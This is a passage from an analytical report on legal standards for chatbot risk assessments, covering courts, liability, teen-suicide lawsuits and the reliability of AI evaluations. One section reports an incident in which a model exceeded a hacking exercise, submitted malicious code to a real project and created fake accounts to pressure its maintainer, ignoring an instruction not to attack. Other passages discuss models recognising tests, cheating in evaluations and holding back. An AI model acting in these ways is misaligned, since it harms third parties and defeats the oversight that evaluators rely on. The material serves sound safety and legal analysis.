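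The provider also has to keep old versions of the assessment. Ofcom asks for at least three years, while EU product safety law and the Code require ten years for their main documentation. It is simplest to keep the whole file for ten years, except for real users' conversations, which the GDPR allows a provider to keep only as long as it needs them.

### Publication and trade secrets

Under the DSA, a provider must publish the results of its risk assessment within three months of receiving the audit report. Ofcom's *Online safety industry bulletin* (2025) gave October 2026 as the expected date for the summaries that the OSA requires from certain large services.

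The DSA allows a long gap between an assessment and its publication. The Commission received X's first assessment on 14 September 2023, but X published it more than 14 months later, on 27 November 2024, the last permitted day. If OpenAI finishes its first assessment on 31 December 2026 and takes as long to publish it, the public will first read it in about March 2028, when the model it describes may be long out of use.

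A journalist tried to get X's assessment sooner by asking the Commission for it in September 2023. The Commission refused without examining which parts were sensitive, saying it could presume that disclosure would harm X's commercial interests and, later, its own investigation of X. The European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, called this maladministration. In her *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* (2025), she asked the Commission to examine the report itself and release as much as possible, including parts that X blacked out in the published version.

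The Commission rejected the recommendation. It argued that early release would deprive companies of their right to remove confidential information, and that disclosure would damage the trust its dialogue with them depends on. It also described wanting to check a platform's compliance as a private interest. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* (2026) confirmed the finding of maladministration in May 2026, but MLex's *Refusal of access to X risk report under EU digital law* (2026) notes that it is not legally binding.

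The Ombudsman has the better argument. A company can't expect complete secrecy for a report that it must eventually publish, and several services have published theirs before the audit was finished. She also points out that providers must cooperate with the Commission whether or not they trust it. Her reply is weaker on candour, because a company that hands over its report to avoid a fine may still leave out its doubts.

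The example service's provider could publish most of the entry on the 15-year-old, including the seven failures in 300 voice conversations. It should withhold the wording of the disguised questions, since a reader could use them to get past the filter. The failure rate is not a trade secret merely because publishing it would embarrass the company.

### Candid findings and lawsuits

A provider's lawyers may worry more about a lawsuit than about press coverage. If a girl dies after a conversation like the one in the scenario, her family could use the entry to argue that the company foresaw her death and released the chatbot anyway. The Code's signatories recognise that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but that statement does not bind a court or mention risk assessments.

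A provider could reasonably worry that its own records will be used against it. The Commission's second case against Temu relies partly on the company's own list of high-risk products. A provider could respond by testing less, or by discussing bad results only in meetings.

Leaving a danger out of the assessment can also create legal problems, however. A provider whose assessment didn't mention suicidal teenagers would have to explain why it never considered a danger that other companies had published figures on. Under the DSA and the OSA, a missing or evasive assessment can lead to a fine even if nobody has been hurt. And internal messages may show that staff knew about the problem, which would make the omission look deliberate.

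The most damaging record is a serious finding that nobody acted on. The provider can reduce that danger by recording, next to each finding, what it did in response, when, and why it did no more. It should also state facts precisely. "The chatbot stopped urging the user to get help in 7 of 300 tests" is more useful to an engineer than "voice is unsafe for children", and fairer to the company.

Lawmakers could go further and bar families from using risk assessments in court. Providers might then write more openly, but families would lose what may be the best evidence of what the provider knew.

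## What standard of evidence a court could apply

A court could have to judge the provider's evidence in three kinds of case. Somebody might challenge the risk assessment itself, the provider might appeal against a regulator's decision about it, or an injured user's family might sue and use it as evidence. What the court does with a test result depends on three separate rules:

- **Admissibility** is whether the court may hear the evidence at all.
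- **The standard of proof** is how convincing the evidence must be. In British and US civil cases, it is usually enough to show that something is more likely than not.
- **The standard of review** is how closely the court checks a judgement that the provider or a regulator has already made.

A judge might admit a provider's estimate as evidence, doubt that it is right and still decline to overturn it, because the law leaves making the estimate to the provider.

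### Bridges and the review of an assessment

The leading British case on data protection impact assessments (DPIAs) concerns facial recognition. In December 2017 and March 2018, South Wales Police scanned crowds in Cardiff and compared the faces with watchlists. Edward Bridges, who was there both times, challenged the practice and the police's DPIA, written under the law-enforcement counterpart of Article 35.

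In *R (Bridges) v CCSWP and SSHD*, the High Court held in 2019 that the police had to comply with the duty to carry out a DPIA, and that a reasonable attempt to comply was not enough. But the court would not substitute its own view for theirs on every point, since an assessment requires "reasonable judgement based on reasonable enquiry and consideration". A DPIA would fail if its author had started from a demonstrably false premise or had done the work in a way that was "clearly lacking". If the author had been conscientious, a court would "overstep the mark" by second-guessing the result. The police's DPIA passed, and the ICO later applied the same test to Snap.

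The Court of Appeal reversed that result in *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales* (2020). It agreed that some criticisms of the DPIA were unjustified, because the document explained how the system worked and discussed privacy. However, the DPIA assumed that the scanning respected the right to private life. The court held that the scanning breached that right, because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The DPIA had therefore not properly assessed the risks or the safeguards.

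A careful assessment can therefore fail because of a legal mistake. If the provider of the example service assumed that 15-year-olds could validly consent to its use of their health data, and a court disagreed, the DPIA would fail even if the test results were good.

The police also lost on their duty, as a public body, to consider the risk of discrimination. The High Court had seen no firm evidence that the software was biased. The Court of Appeal held that this did not help the police, because they had never checked for bias themselves or had anyone independent check, and the manufacturer had kept the necessary details confidential. Private companies do not have this duty, but the High Court had compared it with the duty to write a DPIA. By the same reasoning, a company that runs a chatbot on somebody else's model should not simply accept the developer's word that the model is safe for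 teenagers.

### "Suitable and sufficient" in workplace cases

British courts have already applied the phrase "suitable and sufficient", which the Online Safety Act uses, in cases about injuries at work. In *Kennedy v Cordia* (2016), a home carer in Glasgow slipped on an icy path and injured her wrist. Her employer had assessed the risk of slipping, rated it tolerable and told staff to wear suitable footwear. The Supreme Court held that the assessment was inadequate because the employer had not considered anti-slip attachments for shoes before relying on instructions. A chatbot provider that relied on a notice telling teenagers to speak to an adult, without considering a stronger safeguard, would be open to the same criticism.

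An employer cannot plead ignorance of a danger that a proper assessment would have revealed. The Court of Appeal applied that rule in *Allison v London Underground* (2008), where a train driver injured her hand using a brake handle. The company should have asked an ergonomist about the handle's design.

The claimant must still show that the poor assessment caused the injury. In *Uren v Corporate Leisure* (2011), the Court of Appeal explained that a failure to assess risk leads to liability only if a proper assessment would probably have produced a precaution that would probably have prevented the injury. The family of the 15-year-old in the example might show that a proper assessment would have led to a one-hour limit on voice, but they would also have to show that she would probably not have opened a new chat when the hour ended.

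A court might read the phrase differently in the Online Safety Act, because an employer can watch how staff work more easily than a provider can watch private conversations.

### Appeals against a regulator's decision

The EU courts do not normally redo the European Commission's complex technical or economic judgements. They correct mistakes of law, fact and procedure, but overturn the judgement itself only for a "manifest error", meaning an obvious one.

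That standard is stricter than it sounds. In *Tetra Laval* (2005), the Commission had blocked a drinks-carton maker from buying a maker of plastic-bottle machines because it predicted that the company would use its strength in cartons to dominate the market for those machines. The Court of Justice upheld a ruling against the Commission. It held that judges must check whether the evidence is "factually accurate, reliable and consistent", whether it includes everything needed to assess a complex situation, and whether it can support the conclusion. A prediction that depends on a long chain of cause and effect needs particularly convincing evidence.

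In the earlier example, a regulator held 300 test conversations and received six fasting plans. If the Commission fined the provider on that evidence, the provider could try to show that the testers had used an old version (accuracy), that doctors disagreed about the answers (reliability), or that the Commission had ignored logs of real conversations (completeness). It would not have to prove that its own estimate was right.

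In *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002), the court upheld an EU ban on an antibiotic used to make farm animals grow faster. The EU had banned it because bacteria might become resistant to it and spread to people, although the EU's scientific committee had not found enough evidence for a ban. The court relied on the precautionary principle, which allows authorities to act before a danger is fully proved. But it held that authorities cannot act on a purely hypothetical risk, that they need as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow, and that they must give scientific reasons if they depart from expert advice.

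An authority could rely on *Pfizer* to restrict long voice conversations for teenagers before anyone had proved that such conversations cause suicides. It would need more than an anecdote, but a well-designed set of simulated conversations might be enough. The judgment concerns what public authorities may do and does not set a standard for companies' own assessments.

The EU courts have wider powers over the size of a fine. Both the Digital Services Act and the AI Act give them "unlimited jurisdiction" to cancel, reduce or increase it, so a provider that appeals could in theory end up with a larger fine.

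In the UK, how closely a tribunal reviews a decision depends on which regulator made it. The First-tier Tribunal can reconsider the facts behind an ICO penalty and reach its own view. An appeal against an Ofcom penalty goes to the Upper Tribunal, which must apply judicial review principles and so mainly examines whether Ofcom acted lawfully and rationally. A tribunal could therefore reassess the same estimate of risk to teenagers from scratch in an ICO appeal but not in an Ofcom appeal.

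### Who has to prove a breach

The Commission must prove a breach before it can fine a provider, and under the approach EU courts take in competition cases, the company gets the benefit of any doubt. Data protection law reverses part of this burden, because the controller must be able to show that it complies. After hackers stole data from Bulgaria's tax agency, the Court of Justice held in 2023 that the agency had to prove its security measures were appropriate. National courts also had to examine the substance of those measures, which is closer scrutiny than the High Court applied in *Bridges*.

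In a claim for compensation, the injured person normally has to prove the case. The provider holds much of the evidence about a chatbot, so rules on disclosure and presumptions can decide the outcome.

### Negligence and the cost of care

A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care and somebody is injured as a result. The US judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody aboard. Under his formula, failing to take a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it and L is the size of the loss. If the precaution would only reduce the probability of harm, P is the amount of that reduction.

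The second model that reads whole conversations is such a precaution, and it was worth its cost if there were more than about 58 failures a week. The provider estimated "up to 103", so a family might think they had already proved negligence.

It would not have done so, because 103 is a 95% upper bound and a civil court asks only what is more likely than not. If every failure rate had looked equally plausible before the test, then after the clean result the true number would be as likely to be above 24 a week as below it, with only about a 19% chance of exceeding 58. A cautious provider should still plan for 103, but the family would need more evidence, such as failures in real conversations, including the one that preceded the girl's death.

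Courts rarely calculate whether a company was negligent. A US jury usually decides what a reasonable company would have done, and English judges weigh, without a formula, the likelihood and seriousness of an injury against the cost of preventing it.

Many US states apply a similar risk-utility test to product design. The claimant typically has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. The family could find that alternative in the provider's list of rejected safeguards. But in California, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. California also allows a claim that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

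### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products even if they were not negligent. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", which would have left products launched on that day covered by neither the old law nor the new one. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) corrected the date. Great Britain's own law still follows the old directive.

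According to Recital 13, the European Union Directive covers software that people use over the internet, so the browser version of a chatbot is easier to classify under it than under the General Product Safety Regulation. But the same recital states that information is not a product. In a 2021 case under the old law, an Austrian newspaper had printed advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader was injured. The Court of Justice held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

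A provider could argue that a dangerous chatbot answer is comparable to the horseradish column. The comparison is weak in the 15-year-old's case, because the alleged defects would include a failed filter and a design that encouraged three-hour conversations. It is stronger for a single wrong answer about a mushroom, although software rather than a journalist produced that answer.

Under the Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable use, its ability to learn and the needs of its intended users. The Directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, so distress without a recognised condition would not be enough to support a claim.

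If a claimant shows that a claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. A manufacturer that does not comply faces a presumption that the product was defective. Under the Directive, a court also presumes a defect if:

- the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use;
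- the case is too technically complex for the claimant to prove fully, but a defect is likely.

A court presumes that the defect caused the damage if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect. It can also presume causation in a complex case where the causal link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. A missing risk analysis might not trigger the presumption about safety requirements, because the provider could argue that the requirement concerns paperwork and that the missing document injured no one. Evidence that the chatbot did not meet the duty to be safe would help the claimant more.

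Two earlier rulings described in Mondaq's *Defective by design* could also help claimants. In *Boston Scientific* (2015), the Court of Justice held that a pacemaker from a group with an abnormally high failure rate could count as defective without proof that the device itself was faulty. In *Sanofi Pasteur* (2017), it allowed national courts to infer a defect and its effect from serious, specific and consistent evidence, even without scientific agreement. A family that could not reproduce a chatbot's exact reply might rely on the failure rate of that version. The family would have to establish what rate is normal, and no official figure exists for chatbots.

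The manufacturer has a "development risk" defence if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The company's own knowledge is irrelevant. Mock and colleagues have published a test of how chatbots respond when a teenager refuses help, so a provider could hardly claim that nobody could have discovered this. The defence also covers the period in which the manufacturer controls the product, which can be the whole life of an online chatbot. Member states may exclude the defence in some circumstances.

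A risk assessment can also affect how long a provider is exposed to claims. A "substantial modification" can restart the usual ten-year limit on claims, and one test of whether an update qualifies is whether the provider foresaw the change in its initial risk assessment. But a provider that wrote a vague list of future updates to avoid a restart would be recording dangers that it then had to deal with.

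### Chatbot cases in the United States

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first case to test these ideas on a chatbot. Megan Garcia sued in 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide following months of conversations on Character.AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of the claims. The judge allowed product liability claims about the app's design, rather than the ideas its characters expressed, and was not prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court did not rule on whether the company had assessed the risk properly.

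In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide alleged that OpenAI's own systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. If they prove this, the company would find it hard to argue that it could not have noticed the danger. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that many private cases in California now form one coordinated proceeding. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced further suits in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

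State governments have also brought cases. Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* describes the suit as a model for other states and notes that Kentucky's outside lawyers helped lead the opioid litigation. In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. CNN's Gold lists its claims as deceptive practices, negligence and product liability. *Multiple US states subpoena OpenAI over ChatGPT user safety amid IPO push* (Mealha, 2026) reports that in the same month a coalition of states demanded documents about how ChatGPT protects its users.

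Florida's complaint against OpenAI shows how a company's testing can become evidence against it. According to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, the state alleges that OpenAI evaluated GPT-4o for one week, that its chief executive overruled safety staff who wanted longer, and that the team responsible for catastrophic risks later called the process "squeezed". The EU's Code of Practice gives 20 business days, about four times as long, as an example of enough time. But a short test does not prove that the model was defective, and Florida would still have to show what a longer test would have found.

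Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix write that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful. The complaints also cite whistleblowers, inadequate testing and OpenAI's own admissions about a security incident. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will continue to improve them.

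Texas also sued OpenAI in October (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). California sued in November, calling the company a public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

A company's private risk assessment is especially important when a state sues over deceptive statements. The state may not have to prove that the chatbot caused a particular death if it can show that the company's public claims were misleading. The example service's entry on the 15-year-old gives a range of up to 16 deaths or permanent disabilities a year. If the service were advertised as "safe for teenagers", the contrast could be more damaging than either document alone, and the remedy would be to correct the advertising.

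### Which evidence a court may hear

Admissibility matters most in the United States, where judges decide which expert evidence a jury may hear. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering an expert must show that it is more likely than not that the testimony:

- will help the jury or judge;
- is based on sufficient facts or data;
- comes from reliable principles and methods;
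- applies them reliably to the case.

The Supreme Court listed factors for judges to consider when deciding whether to admit scientific testimony in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), a case about whether a morning sickness drug caused birth defects. The factors include whether the method can be tested and has been, whether other experts have reviewed it, its known or potential error rate, whether standards control its use, and whether specialists generally accept it. The list is flexible, and a method does not have to satisfy every item.

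Sound data can still fail to support an expert's conclusion. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), experts argued that exposure to a chemical had contributed to an electrician's lung cancer, relying partly on studies of infant mice injected with much larger doses. The Supreme Court held that a judge may exclude an opinion if there is "too great an analytical gap" between it and the data. A lawyer could raise the same objection if an expert used short typed tests to predict what happens in three-hour voice conversations.

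British courts ask similar questions less formally. In *Kennedy v Cordia*, the Supreme Court considered whether an expert would assist the court, had the necessary knowledge, was impartial and drew on a reliable body of knowledge. The EU courts, which have no general equivalent of Rule 702, can hear almost any evidence and decide how reliable it is.

US rules leave a gap if a company presents AI output without an expert. Suppose an engineer testifies that a language model graded 3,000 conversations and found no failures, but cannot explain how it graded them. Rule 702 would cover an expert who relied on those grades, but it does not clearly cover the engineer. A proposed Rule 707 would have applied the same reliability requirements to both.

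The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) decided in May not to advance the proposal after mixed public comments. It redrafted the rule so that a party would ordinarily need an expert to explain the AI system, but a court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. That proof might be a validation study showing a low error rate. The committee (2025) had already suggested that such a study could support output nobody can explain. For the grading model, the provider could offer a comparison with clinicians' grades.

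The Committee scheduled a symposium for October on whether a rule is needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as moving towards shelving the project. Even if the project continues, the rule was more than three years from taking effect as of May, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). The law professor Jeffrey Bellin would instead treat AI output as hearsay, which courts normally exclude unless an exception applies, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026).

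### From lenient to strict

The table arranges the possible standards by how much they require of a provider. Their names are descriptive, and a court may combine several standards.

| Standard | Where something like it exists | Case for it | Case against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Complete paperwork:** the assessment exists, is on time and covers the required subjects | The basic duty under most of these laws | Anyone can check it cheaply | A provider can fill in every heading and learn nothing |
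| **Conscientious judgement:** the provider considered the main questions and reached a rational answer | The High Court in *Bridges* | Judges leave technical choices to people who know the service | A sincere provider may never have looked for the danger |
| **Reasonable enquiry:** the provider looked for what a competent assessor would have found | *Kennedy*, *Allison* and the discrimination ruling in *Bridges* | Ignorance is no excuse | After a death, the missing test can look more obvious than it was |
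| **Evidence that supports the conclusion:** the data are accurate, reliable, consistent and complete enough | *Tetra Laval*, for the Commission's decisions | A court can reject a bad inference without estimating the true risk | For rare harms, neither side may have good enough evidence |
| **The court's own view:** the judge, jury or tribunal decides whether the risk was acceptable | Negligence, the risk-utility test and appeals against ICO penalties | A careful file cannot protect a dangerous product | Two courts may disagree about the same chatbot |
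| **Proof of safety before launch:** the provider shows that the risk is below a fixed limit | Aviation and medicines have comparable systems | The company that profits from the chatbot bears the uncertainty | Showing a failure rate below one in a million would take about three million independent clean tests |

The Product Liability Directive does not fit in the table, because a court can find a chatbot defective however good the assessment was.

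The best test of whether an assessment is adequate is whether the provider made reasonable enquiries and has evidence that supports its conclusion. A judge could then reject the claim that the 3,000 test conversations were independent without deciding how often the chatbot fails. It is more appropriate for the court to form its own view when somebody has been injured, because the injured person's care must be paid for however diligent the provider was. Requiring proof of safety before launch is reasonable only for failures frequent enough that a regulator can set a limit and test whether the chatbot meets it.

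## Whether present evaluation methods could meet these standards

To decide whether a provider's evidence supports its conclusion, a court has to examine the tests that produced that evidence. Many published tests of language models are benchmarks, sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers have reviewed hundreds of benchmarks and repeatedly found the same weaknesses, although some newer methods do better.

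### Whether a benchmark measures what its name suggests

A benchmark has construct validity if its score is good evidence of what it is meant to measure. A test of "harmlessness" might instead measure how often a model refuses requests, in which case a chatbot that refused to tell a suicidal girl where to find help would score well.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 53% of the articles gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to. These percentages are approximate, since two experts separately read each article in a sample and their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance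 and 1 is perfect.

Safety benchmarks have similar problems. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 of them and recommends better measures of probability and closer use of established risk management. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) covers 40 benchmarks for AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks. None of the 40 systematically measures how safety declines over a long interaction, and nobody has checked their results against real incidents. An assessor would need both the measurement and the check to evaluate the 15-year-old's three-hour conversation.

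One way to check a benchmark is to compare it with others. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), tests of the same ability should give similar results, and tests of different abilities should not. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) cites earlier studies in which safety benchmarks gave substantially inconsistent results, while many of their scores rose with a model's general ability. A higher safety score reported by a provider may therefore reflect little more than the model's greater general ability.

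### Error bars and repeatable results

Only 16% of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Suppose one chatbot passes 90 of 100 test conversations and another passes 93. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 5 points in favour of the first to 11 points in favour of the second, so the test can't establish which is safer. With 2,000 conversations each, the same three-point gap would be convincing.

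Results also depend on settings that a reader may not see. The UK government's AI Security Institute reports that AI agents' measured abilities change when testers give them more computing power. It also found cheating in all its tests of hacking ability, so a high score may not reflect the skill being tested.

Other people can repeat a test only if they know such details. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) argues that disclosure is worst where it matters most. Outsiders can check a model's benchmark score more easily than a claim that the model is "safe enough". The paper proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, require authors who make safety claims to meet reproducibility standards, and a court could ask the same of an expert witness.

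### Right once and right every time

A chatbot that usually gives a safe answer may still be unsafe for people who talk to it every day. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently 18 models answer questions by giving each model 136 groups of four closely related questions, with each question asked six times. Most people would find the questions easy. One example is counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them.

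The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. But on average they passed only 86% of question groups when tested for consistency, which required answering all four questions in a group correctly four times each. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries but by 29.4 points on consistency.

If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would get all 16 answers right only 61% of the time. The best models did better because their errors clustered in particular questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, which a single run can detect. The other half came from questions it got right only sometimes, which a single run will often miss.

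In Kelly and colleagues' tests with picture puzzles, failures on similar questions were only weakly correlated, at 0.09 to 0.20 for the 12 best models. The example service's provider assumed a correlation of 0.5 between failures on variants of the same suicide scenario. If the lower figures applied, its upper bound of 83 failures a week would fall to between 27 and 42, before allowing for failures the grader missed. But picture puzzles are a poor guide to conversations about suicide, and Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had answered wrongly. The provider should measure the correlation in its own tests.

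### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. Needham and colleagues (2025) asked nine models whether each of 1,000 records came from a test or from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best score in that study was 0.83, or 0.95 for records of AI agents at work. A score of 0.83 means that, given one test and one real conversation, the model would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. *EvalDetectBench* also tested 12 models on newer material. They scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three large developers did better than its predecessors.

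A model's recognition that it is being tested matters only if it changes the model's behaviour. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers altered a model's internal signals of test awareness and its safety-related behaviour changed. A model might behave better because it thinks someone is watching, or worse because it thinks no real person can get hurt, so an assessor can't add a fixed correction to the score. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, adds that safety claims can mislead unless researchers state which kind of awareness they measured.

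More realistic tests can make it harder for a model to tell that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort test records from real conversations. It labelled at least 98.9% of records from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for OpenAI's replayed conversations was close to the rate for real ones. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the model mentioned being tested during tests and in ordinary use. The rates were about the same, except in one set of tests in which testers tried to get round its safeguards. A provider could publish this comparison next to each safety score, although a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

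### A model whose answers and actions disagreed

In July 2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, a hacking exercise to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models with internet access and with some safety filters off, to find out what they can do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 acted outside the exercise in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) says the incident caused no real-world harm.

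The model had described the people it was attacking as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether that explained its conduct. They restarted the task just before the attack, this time with no connection to the real internet, and edited the model's notes on its earlier work to include as many as 16 signs that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise.

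With about four edits, Mythos 5 began to say more often than not, when asked directly, that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. With all 16 edits, it still attacked in all 25 runs. When the notes also included an instruction not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 runs. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. For some of them, this gap between answers and actions shrank or disappeared when the researchers reworded the question.

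The researchers studied only hacking tasks, so the result doesn't show that chatbots behave this way with teenagers. It is still a good reason to distrust a chatbot's answers about what it should do as evidence of what it will do. A chatbot may answer correctly when a tester asks what it should do if a suicidal girl refuses help, and then do something else two hours into a conversation with one.

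Opus 5.5, a newer model, made no attacks in these replays, but it showed more awareness that it might be in a test of its conduct. AISI could not tell whether newer Anthropic models were better behaved or better at spotting tests.

In a separate review of four similar incidents, Anthropic writes that its pre-release checks had given no indication of misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. Anthropic first said the models appeared to believe their targets were simulated. It now regrets making such strong claims based only on what the models said they believed. A court should likewise be careful with a provider's explanation of why its chatbot gave a harmful answer.

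### Whether tests predict what happens after release

A test is most useful to a risk assessment if it predicts what the chatbot will do once people use it. Williams and colleagues compared OpenAI's replay method with its standard set of difficult prompts, including on types of disallowed content whose real rate later rose by at least half or fell by at least a third. For these types, the replays predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, while the difficult prompts did so 54% of the time, only slightly better than chance.

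The sample was small, since the two percentages fit 12 and 7 correct predictions out of 13. But the difficult prompts resemble the tests that most providers publish, and a provider that relied on such tests alone could easily mistake a more dangerous version for a safer one.

The largest errors in the replay forecasts came mainly from differences between the test setup and the live service, such as how the model's tools worked, and engineers can fix much of this mismatch. Without those differences, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

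A more basic limit is that the same model graded the conversations before and after release. If it missed some kind of dangerous reply, it would miss it both times, and the forecast would still look accurate. The study also measured bad replies rather than injuries. To find out whether safer test results mean fewer injured people, researchers would have to link those results to medical or incident records.

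### Five claims against the ladder of standards

For any claim, a provider can meet the two lowest standards, complete paperwork and conscientious judgement, if it does the work and states the limits. The table shows how well current evidence meets the four stricter standards.

| Claim | Reasonable enquiry | Evidence that supports the conclusion | The court's own view | Proof of safety before launch |
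|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model did this in a test | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, though it can disprove safety |
| This version fails less often than that one | Yes | Often | Often | No, since both may be unsafe |
| The failure rate among defined users is below a limit | Yes | For frequent failures | For frequent failures | Rarely |
| The service causes a given amount of injury | Yes, with medical evidence | No | Not from tests alone | No |
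| The model cannot enable a catastrophe | Yes | Only for weak models | Only for weak models | No |

If the provider kept the transcript, the model version and the settings, a judge can check a claim that the model did something in a test by reading what the chatbot wrote. The main dispute will be about grading. Kelly and colleagues had a second model check the answers that their grader had marked wrong, and it flagged only 3% as possibly right. That check could not find wrong answers that the grader had accepted, which are the more dangerous errors in a safety test. A provider should therefore have people check samples of both accepted and rejected answers.

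Evidence that one version of a chatbot fails less often than another is good when both face the same realistic conversations, enough times to rule out chance. Such evidence could matter a great deal in a lawsuit, because a family may need to show that a safer design was available. The comparison is unreliable if one version recognises the test more often, as AISI found with newer models.

Present methods can sometimes show that the failure rate among defined users is below a limit. Suppose the limit is one failure in 100 typed conversations with adults. If clinicians read 3,000 real conversations chosen at random and found ten failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 0.57%, and a court could accept the claim. A provider can do this only after release, and only for users whose conversations it may read. No present method comes close to showing that the failure rate in teenagers'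 voice conversations is below one in a million.

The claim also needs a time period. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more while a single model was in use than between successive models, perhaps partly because OpenAI changed the system prompt.

The example service's entry on the 15-year-old puts the remaining harm at between 0.2 and 16 cases a year. That range reflects the uncertainty in the estimate, but it is too wide to support a single figure for how much injury the service causes. After reading a girl's messages and hearing from her family and from doctors, a court can still decide that a chatbot caused her death, but that decision would not give the provider a rate of injury among its other users.

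Tests can support the claim that a model cannot enable a catastrophe if the model fails even simple parts of the task after skilled people have tried hard to get the best out of it. This argument weakens as models improve, because a failed attempt may then reflect too little computing power, a poor choice of tools or a model that held back. Even a very large test can miss a rare safety failure. One successful demonstration, however, is enough to refute the claim.

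### OpenAI's forecasts under the Daubert factors

If OpenAI offered its GPT-5.4 forecasts to a US court as evidence of how often the model breaks its rules, the forecasts would do well on the first *Daubert* factor, which is whether the method can be and has been tested. Williams and colleagues registered three hypotheses in advance and fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates. They also reported that one hypothesis failed.

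The method also has a published error rate, which includes the forecast that was 21 times too low. An opposing lawyer would use that figure to attack the method, but many kinds of expert evidence are presented without any error rate.

There is less evidence on outside review. Li and colleagues studied replacing the end of a real conversation with a new model's replies. Even after they replaced nine messages, the original model's style still affected how much the conversation looked like a test. Outsiders can't repeat the main study because its conversations are private. They can use public conversations, but these predicted which of two models would behave better only 64% of the time.

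OpenAI set its own standards for the work and changed the procedure after GPT-5.4's release, though before looking at the results. The method is also still far from generally accepted. The developer of Beam uses a similar comparison of test awareness, but Anthropic describes building tests that represent how a model behaves in use as an open research problem.

A judge could reasonably admit the forecasts as evidence about rule-breaking replies in ordinary typed chats. They would be much weaker evidence about the 15-year-old. The study left out conversations with attached files, replaced only one reply at a time and did not measure what happened to users. An expert who used it to estimate suicides would face the objection in *Joiner* that the gap between the data and the opinion is too great.

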